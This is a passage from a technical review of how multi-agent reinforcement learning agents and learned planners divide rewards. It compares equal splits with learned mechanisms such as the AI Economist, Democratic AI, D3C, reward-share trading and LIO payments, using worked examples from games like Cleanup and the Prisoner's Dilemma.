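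The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of overlapping ranges. If everybody knows that the harvester's outside option never exceeds 8 and the cleaner's never exceeds 3, the designer can offer 8.5 and 3.5 without asking anything, and both will always accept. An equal split of the total also gives neither agent a reason to lie, since each is offered 6 whatever they report. The theorem also may not hold when values can take only a few separate levels. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

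### Members who arrive at different times

A designer may also have to decide how to pay members before the group is complete. For example, a start-up pays its founders before it knows who will join later. In *Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games*, Aziz, Guo and Sun (2025) study rules that must divide each increase in value immediately and can never take a payment back.

A sharing rule can give agents a reason to delay joining. Suppose two agents are worth nothing separately and 10 together. If each newcomer receives the value it adds, the second to join gets all 10, so both wait. If each increase is instead split equally among everyone who has joined, including the newcomer, both get 5 in either order and neither gains by waiting.

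Aziz and colleagues set four requirements. No agent should gain by delaying its arrival. A newcomer that adds value should receive something immediately. Earlier members that the group still depends on should get part of every later increase. An agent that adds nothing to any group should receive nothing. Sharing each increase equally among everyone present meets all but the last requirement, because members that add nothing also get a share.

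Excluding the useless members and sharing equally among the rest meets all four requirements, but it can take an extremely large amount of computation, because the rule may have to check an agent's effect on every possible subgroup to establish that the agent is useless. The paper proves that any equal-sharing rule that meets the four requirements needs, in the worst case, a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Unequal weights avoid this problem. The paper describes a family of weighted rules that need a number of checks proportional to n², where n is the number of agents. For 30 agents, n² is 900, while the number of subgroups is more than a billion. Of the rules in that family that meet the requirements, one has the most even weights.

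The participation condition is harder to satisfy. If a newcomer could earn alone everything it adds to the group, paying it that much leaves none of the added value for the earlier members. When newcomers always add at least what they could earn alone, the rule can first pay each of them what it could earn alone and then share the remainder, much like an equal split of the surplus. All these rules assume the designer can look up the value of any group, so they address strategic timing but not private information.

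### Planners that learn the rule

A good rule is hard to work out on paper when the game lasts many rounds and the members differ. A planner can instead learn one by trial and error, adjusting the division to improve some measure of the group's success. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews such work on auctions, taxes and redistribution.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set taxes in a simulated economy while the agents in it learned how to earn. In a simple economy with a known optimum, the planner found the tax policy that economic theory recommends. In more complex economies, it achieved higher total welfare and a better trade-off between equality and productivity than the baseline policies. Because the agents were self-interested reinforcement learners, these results are more relevant to artificial agents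 than experiments with people are.

Unlike a fixed rule, a planner that is still learning does not give the agents a stable target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that training is unstable because each side's problem changes as the other learns. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the agents adapt to random taxes before introducing the planner. The survey also notes that the ranking of tax policies depends on which measure of social welfare the researchers choose.

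### Rules that people voted for

DeepMind tested a learned rule against equal shares with human players in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). Groups of four played a ten-round investment game. Each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three all received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before the rule divided it. Under an equal split, a player got back 1.6/4 = 0.4 of each coin they contributed, and contributions declined over the rounds.

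The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate earlier human players, because training a planner on live players would have taken too long. They then trained a planner to win the votes of these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played under the learned rule and under a rival, and voted on which to use in a further paid game. There were three rivals:

| Rival rule | How it pays | Votes for the learned rule |
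|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | the same to everyone | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |

The learned rule was closest to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. When the starting amounts were most unequal, voters had no reliable preference between those two rules.

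Koster and colleagues also trained a planner on simulated players that maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. When players started with unequal amounts, this planner paid mostly the three poorer ones. In games with real people, the richest player then stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Overall, 57.2% of voters preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well. A planner's rule can therefore depend heavily on the behaviour of the players used to train it, and a rule that suits people may not suit reinforcement learners.

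### Keeping a common pool alive

Votes measure popularity, which is different from welfare. A later paper, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), trained the planner to maximise the players' total earnings. The game began with a pool of 200 units. Each round, the planner allocated units from the pool to four players, who kept as many as they liked and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200, and the game ended if it ran out.

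Forty groups of people played up to 40 rounds under each rule. The table shows how many games survived and the Gini coefficient of players' earnings, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one player earns everything.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | All four players still active in those games | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | always | about 0.1 |
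| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | always | about 0.1 |
| Proportional to amounts returned | 60% | never | just under 0.4 |
| Learned by the planner | 65% | in 55% of them | just over 0.2 |

Inequality was low under the equal rule mostly because all players earned little. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on. The learned planner also cut off players who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Total earnings under the planner were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, which had the highest total of the fixed rules.

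The researchers then studied the planner and wrote a simpler rule by hand. It mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight on equal shares is

(R/200)^22,

where R is the number of units in the pool. The weight is 1 when the pool is full, about 0.32 at 190 units and about 0.10 at 180. The rule therefore pays almost entirely in proportion to contributions until the pool is nearly full. In a new experiment, it produced total earnings similar to the planner's, with less inequality. A retrained planner later earned somewhat more in total, again with more inequality.

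Players clearly preferred the hand-written rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. The instructions may have influenced them, since they explained how the simple rule worked but described only the planner's goal. Still, a short formula captured most of what the planner had learned. It did better than an equal split because it responded to contributions and to the state of the pool, and it did not need a neural network to do so.

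### Many overlapping pools

In June 2026, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* extended the idea to 50 simulated agents in a network. Each agent has a pool that it shares with its neighbours. An agent that cooperates contributes to its own pool and to each neighbour's, the contributions grow by up to 50%, and the rule divides each pool among its members. An agent with too few resources can't cooperate. With four neighbours each, agents get back at most 1.5/5 = 0.3 of each unit they contribute under equal allocation, so they lose by contributing, which is the kind of loss that makes equal splits fail.

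Equal allocation drove both cooperation and resources to nearly 0. Proportional allocation kept about half of the agents cooperating, but the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65 because agents that stopped contributing soon became too poor to start again. With the learned planner, nearly all agents cooperated and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3. These last figures come from runs of 200 steps on networks in which a few agents have many neighbours.

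A Gini coefficient of 0.3 is low for such networks. Well-connected agents belong to more pools, so even equal allocation with universal cooperation would have produced about 0.28. The planner was rewarded only for the average level of resources, so the low inequality was a by-product that another game might not reproduce.

The planner also relied on existing rules to learn. Without other rules to imitate, it trained successfully in none of eight runs. Letting it imitate equal and proportional allocation still produced no successes. Training succeeded in seven of eight runs after a third rule was added, based on Koster and colleagues' mixture of equal and proportional shares.

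The researchers then approximated the planner with a mixture of three simple allocations: equal shares, proportional shares and a portion kept by the agent at the centre of the pool. The weights depend on how many neighbours that agent has and the average wealth of the pool's members. The formula is simple, although it comes with a table of 46 sets of weights. In runs of 20,000 steps on new networks, the formula sustained high cooperation on all four types of network tested, while the planner's results deteriorated on some of them.

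The rules in the two studies share equally under different conditions, and neither pattern is general. Koster and colleagues' rule shares equally when the common pool is almost full. In the network study, when everyone has the same number of neighbours, the formula gives equal shares a weight of about 40% when local resources are lowest and only 4% in the next band up. The equal portion keeps poor agents from losing the ability to cooperate.

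The agents in the network study learn by imitation. At each step, an agent compares its latest payoff with that of a random neighbour and may copy the neighbour's choice. If the neighbour's payoff is 2 higher, the agent copies with a probability of about 88%. Unlike a reinforcement learner, it does not try to work out which action would earn it the most over time. The results therefore show how allocation rules affect imitators, and learners that plan ahead could respond differently to the same rule.

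### Could the agents have found these rules?

Some recent "regulators" rely on reward shaping, so they can't show what self-interested agents would accept. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) compared whole games of Harvest on measures such as sustainability or equality, trained a model on those comparisons, and replaced the agents' own rewards with the model's predictions. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) learned a reward from games ranked by how well the group withstood disruptions. Combining this reward with individual rewards made two agents less likely to exhaust their shared apples.

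The planners that redistribute resources provide stronger evidence. They show that a learned rule can produce higher total earnings and more cooperation than an equal split when each member bears the cost of contributing. But each planner had a goal that no member of the group had, such as raising the group's total earnings or average resources. It could also observe everyone's contributions and impose any division.

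An agent choosing a rule for its own benefit might not choose the one a designer or planner would. In the network study, the learned rule gave the best-connected agents much less than they would have received from equal splits of the same pools, and gave the least connected much more. The best-connected agents would have had a reason to propose a different rule. Democratic AI came closest to letting members choose a rule, by having people vote between two finished ones.

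## Agents that learn how much of their own reward to share

Without a planner, no agent can impose a division of rewards on the others, but each can give away some of its own. Several methods let agents learn how much to give. A gift lowers the giver's reward immediately, while any benefit to the giver depends on how the others respond later. Whether an agent keeps giving therefore depends largely on the objective it uses to adjust its gifts.

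### Gifts as an ordinary action

The simplest method adds giving to the list of moves. Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup introduced this in 2020 under the name "gifting". Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied a version in which gifts are pure transfers. In a group of N agents, the others share each gift equally, so gifts change agent i's reward by

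−g(i) + (the sum of the others' gifts) / (N − 1),

where g(i) is the amount that agent i gives.

Wang and colleagues proved that, in a game played once, such gifts leave the pure-strategy Nash equilibria (those in which nobody randomises) unchanged. An agent chooses its gift at the same moment as its action, so the gift can't influence what the others do. Whatever they do, the agent would gain g(i) by making the same move and keeping the reward. No agent therefore gives anything in equilibrium, which leaves the original game. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, both players still defect. To change a partner's behaviour, a gift has to depend on that behaviour, as it can in repeated play or under an incentive function or a contract.

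When a game has several equilibria, however, gifts can affect which one the learners reach. In the Stag Hunt that Wang and colleagues used, two hunters get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the level of risk. At −6, hunting is the better choice only if the partner hunts with a probability above 7/8. Agents that start below that probability tend to end up foraging. The researchers followed the exact learning gradients from many starting points and found that the option to give 10 enlarged joint hunting's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which agents learn to hunt together.

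Their explanation is that gifts make hunting less risky, since a lone hunter that receives 10 ends up with 4 instead of −6. But a forager would have received the same 10, so on average the gift does not make hunting any more attractive relative to foraging. With exact gradients, the effect must come from the giver's own learning. Each learning step changes an agent's preference for an action in proportion to

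(the probability of the action) × (its expected payoff − the agent's average payoff).

Suppose both agents hunt without giving 40% of the time, and split the rest equally between foraging without giving, hunting with a gift and foraging with a gift. The partner then hunts 60% of the time, so hunting yields −1.2 on average and foraging yields 1. Leaving aside gifts received, which add the same amount to every action's payoff, the agent's average payoff is −4.32, because it gives away 10 in two rounds out of five. The preference for plain hunting then rises by 0.4 × (−1.2 + 4.32) = 1.25, and the preference for plain foraging by 0.2 × (1 + 4.32) = 1.06. Both rise because giving pulls the average below either payoff, and hunting rises more, despite its lower payoff, because the agent chooses it more often. If the agents are hunting more than 7/8 of the time before they stop giving, they will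 go on hunting. Without gifts, the same two-to-one preference for hunting would shrink from the first step.

Wang and colleagues also trained agents that had to learn the payoffs from experience, with 1,024 runs for each game.

| Stag Hunt | Runs ending in joint hunting, no gifts | Runs ending in joint hunting, gifts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (−10) | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk (−6) | 8.6% | 21.4% |
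| Low risk (−2) | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk, three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Medium risk, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Medium risk, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Even with gifts, about 80% of two-player runs failed to reach joint hunting. When the risk was low, gifts were slightly harmful, possibly because the extra actions made exploration harder. In the one-shot games, gifting helps agents only while they are learning, and they share nothing once their behavior has settled. It therefore cannot replace an equal split in a game such as Escape Room, where someone has to be given reward every time.

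*The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (Belzner, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports the same obstacle in simulated markets of 10, 50 and 100 agents. Each agent chose how much to produce and how much reward to give away, and the others split its gift equally. Total reward rose with the number of agents that could share, but the agents that did not share earned more than those that did. The payoff formula is the same as for gifting, so an agent always did best by giving nothing. Some giving still persisted, perhaps because the algorithm kept a minimum of random variation in each agent's choices and did not allow negative gifts to cancel out positive ones.

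### Following the price of anarchy

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) replaced one-off gifts with lasting weights and gave agents a different reason to change them. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and divide its reward or cost among all the agents, including itself. Each agent starts by keeping 99%. The shares always add up to the original total, and if every weight reaches 1/n, where n is the number of agents, that total is split equally.

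The agents adjust their weights to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means even the worst equilibrium is efficient. In one example, four drivers spread over two routes take 65 minutes each. When a shortcut opens, it is faster for each driver whatever the others do, so all four use it and take 80 minutes each. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

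Agents in the middle of training cannot compute this ratio, because they don't know all the equilibria. Gemp and colleagues therefore considered only the next small learning step. They proved that over such a step the price of anarchy is, to a close approximation, no higher than the largest value among the agents of

1 + Δt × max(0, the growth rate of the agent's cost + a term that depends on its learning gradient),

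where Δt is the size of the step and the cost is what the agent bears after mixing. In the experiments, a constant replaced the gradient term. The bound is useful because rising costs are a symptom of a dilemma. Each agent changes its behaviour to lower its own cost, so if its cost rises anyway, the changes made by others must be hurting it more than its own are helping.

An agent therefore keeps its weights while its mixed cost is falling and changes them when the cost rises. In the video games, where exact gradients are not available, an agent makes a small random change to its weights and keeps the change for a few training steps. If its return falls, it moves the weights in the opposite direction.

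D3C brought the road network's total cost close to the optimum. It also came close to the best possible total reward in Coins, a game in which two agents each earn 1 for any coin they pick up but lose 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour. The agents sometimes went back to taking each other's coins for a while. In five-agent Cleanup, D3C raised both total and individual rewards above those of agents that shared nothing. With equal weights, two agents always cleaned while the other three collected the apples, whereas D3C agents took turns and all earned something. Gemp and colleagues treated the equal-weight groups as the upper limit for total reward, so D3C's advantage over an equal split in this game lies in how the agents divided the work and the apples.

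The small Cleanup map that Yang and colleagues designed is a poor test of D3C, because both D3C agents and agents that shared no reward came close to the best total.

Weights can also reflect which agents have interests in common, unlike an equal split. In a small simulation of an election, two parties had two candidates each, and candidates who attacked a party colleague hurt their own party's chances. The candidates were not told who was on which side, but after 1,000 steps each gave a weight of about 0.46 to itself, 0.46 to its colleague and 0.04 to each rival.

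### Is a D3C agent still self-interested?

The answer depends on whether mixing rewards only shapes training or transfers reward between agents. If it only shapes training, an agent's owner still cares about the original reward, so a self-interested agent should choose its mixing weights to increase that reward. Gemp and colleagues tried this in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It worked with two players but failed with three, five and ten, so they let agents follow their mixed rewards instead.

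If the mixing actually transfers reward between agents, an agent that follows its mixed reward is pursuing what it will receive. But an agent that bears a cost can then pass part of it to others, who cannot refuse. Gemp and colleagues describe this as a form of stealing and say that a market would need a stage at which agents can opt in or out. They also tried a version in which agents could only volunteer to take on others' costs, but it made no significant progress in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

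The agents are arguably still self-interested. They start out almost entirely selfish, they change their weights only when things get worse for them, and in the symmetric games they end up better off. Gemp and colleagues also showed that D3C agents can do well among selfish ones. In their ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma with four selfish players, the formulas give each D3C agent a loss of about 8.2 and each selfish player about 9.8. If all ten were selfish, each would have a loss of 9. But players in this game choose separately whether to cooperate with each of the others, so the D3C agents can refuse to cooperate with the selfish ones. In Cleanup, by contrast, clean water helps everyone, so an agent that shared none of its reward could still benefit from the work of those that did.

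D3C is therefore best seen as a rule that a designer installs in every agent, after which it runs without a central authority. The experiments do not show that an agent's owner would choose to install it.

### Trading shares in each other's rewards

In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023), Kölle, Matheis and colleagues let agents trade shares in each other's rewards, much as investors trade shares in companies. A trade takes place only if both agents want it. Each agent remains self-interested because it maximises what it receives after the trades.

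In the first experiment, two agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. In every round, each agent chose an action and whether to share, and the two pooled their rewards only if both chose to share. Both agents learned to defect. If a partner cooperates and offers to share, an agent gets −1 by doing the same, but 0 by defecting and refusing to share.

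The result changed when shares lasted from one round to the next. Each agent began with all of its own reward, and in any of the 40 rounds the two could swap half of their rewards. They learned to swap and then to cooperate, but they learned slowly and at first drifted towards mutual defection. Once each agent owns half of the other's reward, cooperating is the better action for both, and neither can take its shares back on its own. When the agents traded in steps of 10%, they ended up keeping about 40% of their own rewards. This is more sharing than the game requires, since cooperating is already better for players that keep just under two thirds.

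In Cleanup, Kölle and colleagues moved the trade to the start of each episode. Each of two agents on a small map named the percentage of its own reward it wanted to keep, and the higher figure applied to both, so either could refuse to share by naming 100%. One agent learned to clean and the other to harvest. Their total reward rose from a very low level to about 11, but the researchers could not tell whether it was stable there. Agents under an imposed equal split also divided the work this way, so the result does not show that trading is better than an equal split.

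These agents always exchanged equal fractions of their rewards, so they learned how much to trade but not at what rate. Equal exchange suits identical agents, but the harvester that can earn 7 alone would want more than half of the cleaner's reward in return for half of its own. Kölle and colleagues suggest adding a broker that sets the exchange rate. Their scheme also relies on the simulation to transfer the shared rewards, and in this respect it resembles a binding contract.

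### Preferences that evolve or come built in

An agent may also share because it prefers to. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, evolved such preferences in a population of 50 agents that played Cleanup and Harvest in groups of five. Each agent trained on its own reward plus a bonus, which a small neural network computed from everyone's rewards. The agents learned within games, while evolution slowly modified the networks by copying the successful ones with small random changes.

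The evolved networks depended on how success was defined. In the first arrangement, each agent had its own network, met random partners, and passed its network on if its own return was high. Groups in Cleanup then earned close to nothing, no more than agents without a bonus. A network that makes an agent clean lets the others eat more, so their networks spread instead.

Cooperation did evolve when the researchers ranked agents by how much they had recently cooperated and grouped those of similar rank, so that cleaners benefited from each other's cleaning. Cooperation also evolved with random partners when all five players used the same network and that network was judged by the group's total return. Evolution can therefore produce a willingness to share, but in Cleanup it needed either matching based on observed cooperation or selection based on the group's total return. In the second case,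 the goal of raising the group's return came from outside the agents, as it does with a planner.

A designer can also write the preference directly. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, gave each of two agents the objective

[α × (own reward)^ρ + (1 − α) × (other's reward)^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where the rewards are expected future totals. The number α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and lowering ρ makes inequality more costly. When ρ = 1, the formula is the weighted average that Peysakhovich and Lerer used. For Cleanup, the researchers chose α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, which penalises inequality heavily. If the agents divide 12 evenly, each values the outcome at 6. If one takes all 12, it values the outcome at only 0.03 and the other values it at 2.

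The researchers tested these agents in a version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs. The researchers also trained pairs under an equal split, in which each agent received the average of the two rewards. In all ten of those runs, one agent cleaned and the other only ate, and the pairs' average total was 42% lower. The two kinds of pair spent almost the same time cleaning, but the pairs that shared the work got more apples. In the standard version of the game, both agents learned to clean in six of ten runs under the new objective and in none under the equal split.

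This is one of the few direct comparisons in which another rule clearly beats an equal split on total reward. But the rule is a reward-shaping formula, and Wei and colleagues found its two numbers by trying different values, so the agents did not learn it. An owner who cares only about their own agent's apples would have no obvious reason to adopt the rule.

### Shares that agents tune as they play

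Tilbury and Radke came closer to letting agents replace an equal split themselves. Six agents played Cleanup in three fixed teams of two. Each agent divided its reward between itself, a pool shared with its teammate and a pool shared by all six agents. Its share of each pool was proportional to the fraction of its reward it had committed there, regardless of the amount. Suppose one teammate earns 10 and commits half to the team pool, while the other earns 2 and commits a quarter. The pool holds 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. The first agent committed twice as large a fraction as the second, so it receives 3.67 and the second receives 1.83. Each pool distributes exactly what it takes in.

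The scheme favors agents that earn little. A cleaner with no apples can commit its whole reward without losing anything. If a harvester that earned 10 commits half, the cleaner gets two thirds of the 5 in the pool, or 3.33, and the harvester ends up with 6.67. The harvester would have kept all 10 by committing nothing, so it benefits from sharing only if the cleaner would otherwise stop cleaning.

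Agents need time to discover such a response, so Tilbury and Radke gave each agent one policy to choose its moves in the game and another to choose new sharing fractions every 96 episodes. The second policy learned which fractions led to the highest average reward over that period, measured by the agent's reward after sharing rather than the apples it had picked. Training lasted about 340,000 episodes, enough for roughly 3,500 resets of the fractions. This objective is self-interested if agents actually receive their shares of the pools. If the pools only shape training, an agent could improve its score while picking fewer apples, and its owner would gain nothing.

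All six agents began by putting all their reward into a common pool, which split the total equally. Agents that then tuned the fraction they shared earned 34.2% more than a group that kept the equal split, but a fixed rule under which each pair of teammates shared only with each other did slightly better than tuning. A designer could therefore have obtained all of the gain in total reward just by making the pools smaller. Tuning did distribute reward noticeably more equally than team sharing.

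Tilbury and Radke then froze the unequal fractions that the agents had learned and trained new agents under them. This gave the best result, with slightly more total reward than fixed team sharing and significantly greater equality. Freezing probably helped because the fractions no longer changed from one period to the next. The tuning agents had also chosen their fractions at random a fifth of the time to explore, and freezing removed this randomness.

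The best replacement for the equal split was thus another fixed rule, found through learning. Learning is useful for this search because six agents with three fractions each can combine them in far more ways than a designer could test by hand. But a fixed rule is a weaker replacement than one that agents maintain themselves. The new agents could not change their fractions, so the experiment does not show whether they would have kept them. An agent with unfavourable fractions might have done better by withdrawing.

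### Who does the cleaning

A high total reward can obscure how unevenly agents share the work of cooperation. In Mohamed and colleagues' most productive Cleanup group, each agent trained on its own reward plus the average reward of the others multiplied by a weight. Two of the five agents did nearly all the cleaning, while the richest agent ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. Across all the settings the researchers tried, the one with the highest total return was not the one with the highest Nash welfare.

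The results were similar in the other two games. In Harvest, agents that could observe each other's true rewards collected the most apples, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent. In Escape Room, every group that learned to open the door left the same agents at the lever in every episode. The researchers then gave agents a running record of past returns, which reduced the value of further gains to an agent that was already ahead. This spread the burden of pulling the lever, but the groups earned only about a quarter of the best possible total because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was.

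Under shaping, the cleaners received only a training signal in return for the apples that others ate. If the Cleanup group had instead pooled the reward from its 1,530 apples and split it equally, each agent would have received 306, including the two that did nearly all the cleaning.

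## Learning to pay others while they are learning too

An agent can also pay another agent for a particular action. In two-player Escape Room, a payment of slightly more than 1 covers the loss from pulling the lever, and the payer then earns 10 at the door. Both agents gain, but ordinary reinforcement learners rarely learn to make this exchange.

Suppose agent A pays agent B a reward of 2 for pulling the lever. A loses that reward immediately, but B changes its policy only after the episode, and only slightly, so many episodes may pass before B pulls the lever reliably. Within a single episode, paying never helps A, because if B happens to pull the lever while exploring, A can leave through the door whether it pays or not. A standard learner judges an action by the reward that follows in the same episode, so it learns not to pay. When Yang and colleagues gave such learners an extra action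 for paying each other, they sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely across 20 runs.

The best payment also changes as the agents learn. While B rarely pulls the lever, A has to offer more than 1. Once B pulls it regularly, A can pay less for a while and B will carry on, but if A underpays for too long, B may go back to standing still. B's reward for pulling the lever also keeps changing, because A is still adjusting its payment rule. In larger groups, each agent's best rule depends on everyone else's policies and payments.

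A payer can steady the target by changing its payment rule much more slowly than the recipient changes its behaviour. Yang and colleagues tried a payer that kept its policy fixed for many episodes and then learned from its average reward in a set of test episodes. The joint reward improved, but far more slowly than with their main method, and the approach needed a single recipient that learned quickly. To test each rule, the payer must wait for the recipient to learn how to respond. If that takes 1,000 episodes and the payer tries 100 rules, training takes 100,000 episodes. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) uses a similar arrangement with language models, where one agent updates only after observing several updates by its partner. Christoffersen and colleagues' contract method, covered in the next section, also separates learning into two phases.

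### Following a payment through the recipient's learning

Yang and colleagues call their main method Learning to Incentivize Others, or LIO. It updates payments and behaviour at the same pace, in four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each agent's incentive function, a neural network with parameters η, takes in what the agent observes and what the others did. It outputs a payment to each of them, between 0 and a fixed maximum.
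2. Each agent updates its policy, using its reward from the game plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function according to its own game reward in the second episode and the payments it made in the first.

In step 2, agent j changes its policy parameters from θ(j) to

θ̂(j) = θ(j) + β × Σ [∇ log π(action) × G],

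where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. The learning rate β sets the size of the change, ∇ log π(action) is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and G is the discounted reward from that step onwards. Since G includes payments, an action that earned a payment becomes more likely.

In step 4, agent i adjusts its incentive parameters η(i) to increase

J(i) = its game reward in the second episode − α × the payments it made in the first,

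where α is the weight on the cost of paying. The gradient of the first term is

Σ over j ≠ i of (change in θ̂(j) per change in η(i)) × (change in i's game reward per change in θ̂(j)).

The first factor measures how a payment changed the recipient's policy, and the agent computes it by differentiating the update in step 2. The second measures how much that change helps the payer, and the agent estimates it from the second episode. Suppose that raising the payment for the lever by 0.1 makes B 0.2 percentage points more likely to pull it. If A always goes to the door, it gets 10 when B pulls and −1 otherwise, so the higher payment raises A's expected game reward by 0.002 × 11 = 0.022. A standard learner would miss this effect because it appears only in the next episode.

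This calculation requires a lot of information. In the basic version, each agent has direct access to the others' policies and learning updates. Yang and colleagues also built a decentralised version, in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their actions and simulates their updates. Each agent must still know what the others observe, what rewards they earn and that they learn by reinforcement, but agents with different owners might well keep their rewards private. Recipients also cannot refuse a payment.

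### The Prisoner's Dilemma result and the cost of paying

For a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. The payoffs are the years in prison used earlier: −1 each if both cooperate, −2 each if both defect, and −3 and 0 if only one cooperates. Write C for the payment an agent receives for cooperating and D for the payment it receives for defecting. After an update, its probability of cooperating changes by

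[β / (1 − γ)] × (C − D − 1),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on each round relative to the one before. Cooperating costs the agent 1 whatever its partner does, so cooperation becomes more likely once C exceeds D by more than 1. A payer always gains 2 when its partner cooperates, getting −1 instead of −3 or 0 instead of −2. Each update to the incentive function therefore raises C and lowers D by the same amount. The difference eventually exceeds 1, and both players then learn to cooperate.

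The proof leaves out the cost of paying, and including it can reverse the result. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, raising C by a small amount x raises the partner's probability of cooperating in the next episode by 0.1x, which is worth 0.2x per round to the payer. If the partner already cooperates half the time, the increase costs 0.5x per round, so a payer that bore the full cost would cut the payment. The partner's change in behaviour might repay that cost over many later episodes, but LIO accounts for only one update and so undervalues lasting changes.

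This helps explain why the method is sensitive to α. Yang and colleagues report that a large value drives payments to zero before the agents can learn what payments do. They set α to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to 0.0001 in Cleanup, so a Cleanup agent treated a payment of 1 as a cost of 0.0001. In Escape Room they used the full cost, but the incentive function's learning rate for the cost was a tenth of its rate for the benefit. The experiments show that agents can learn which actions to reward, but they are weaker evidence that a self-interested agent would choose to pay if it bore the full cost.

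### Results in Escape Room and Cleanup

LIO agents came close to the best possible joint reward in Escape Room, which is 9 with two agents and 8 with three agents when two must hold the lever. They also solved a five-agent game. The decentralised version of LIO solved the two- and three-agent games more slowly, while learners that could not reward each other ended with negative rewards.

The division was very uneven. A payment just above 1 is enough to get the lever pulled, which leaves the puller with about 0 and the payer with about 9, instead of the 4.5 each would get from an equal split. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues fixed the roles and paired a LIO payer with an ordinary learner at the lever. The pair quickly came close to the best total of 9, but the outcome failed the participation condition: the ordinary learner averaged less than 0, even counting the payments it received,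 and would have done better by standing still. Early payments had taught it to pull the lever, and because it explored less and less, it often kept pulling after the payments had fallen below the cost of doing so.

In Cleanup, two LIO agents divided the work on both small maps, with one cleaning the water and the other harvesting apples and rewarding the cleaner. They collected nearly as much as a central controller trained on the joint reward, while ordinary learners cleaned the water and then competed for the apples. Yang and colleagues tested a harvester's incentive function on scripted partners at several points in training. Early on, it gave more reward for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses, probably because the harvester's real partner no longer missed and the network had stopped distinguishing the two cases.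 A learned rule can thus become less accurate in situations that no longer occur in training.

### When the scale of rewards changes

An incentive that is large enough now may be too small if rewards change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the maximum LIO incentive was 3. Multiplying every payoff by 4 would leave the strategic problem the same but raise the reward an agent loses by cooperating from 1 to 4, which is more than the maximum incentive. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that LIO cooperated well at the original scale of a Prisoner's Dilemma but deteriorated after rescaling.

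Their alternative, DRIVE, exchanges differences in reward. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported reward. With two agents, the first adds the reply to its reward and the second subtracts it. Suppose one agent repeatedly defects and gets 0 while its partner cooperates and gets −3. The cooperator replies with −3 − 0 = −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does, and multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change that.

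Altmann and colleagues tested four patterns of reward change, including steady growth, decay and sudden steps, in games with up to 12 agents. Agents using DRIVE kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when rewards came close to zero. LIO handled the changes in a four-agent coin-collecting game, but its agents cooperated less in the other games. The experiments did not include an equal split, which also resolves this dilemma whatever common factor scales the rewards.

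DRIVE also depends on honest replies. Suppose both agents cooperate and get −1, but one claims an average of −5. Its reply of −4 then lowers its partner's reward to −5 and raises its own to 3. In larger groups, gains and losses also need not cancel. If one defector reports 0 to two exploited neighbours with averages of −3, the defector loses 3 but each neighbour gains 3. The extra 3 would have to come from outside the group, so with more than two agents DRIVE is better described as reward shaping than as a transfer.

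### Help that nobody sees

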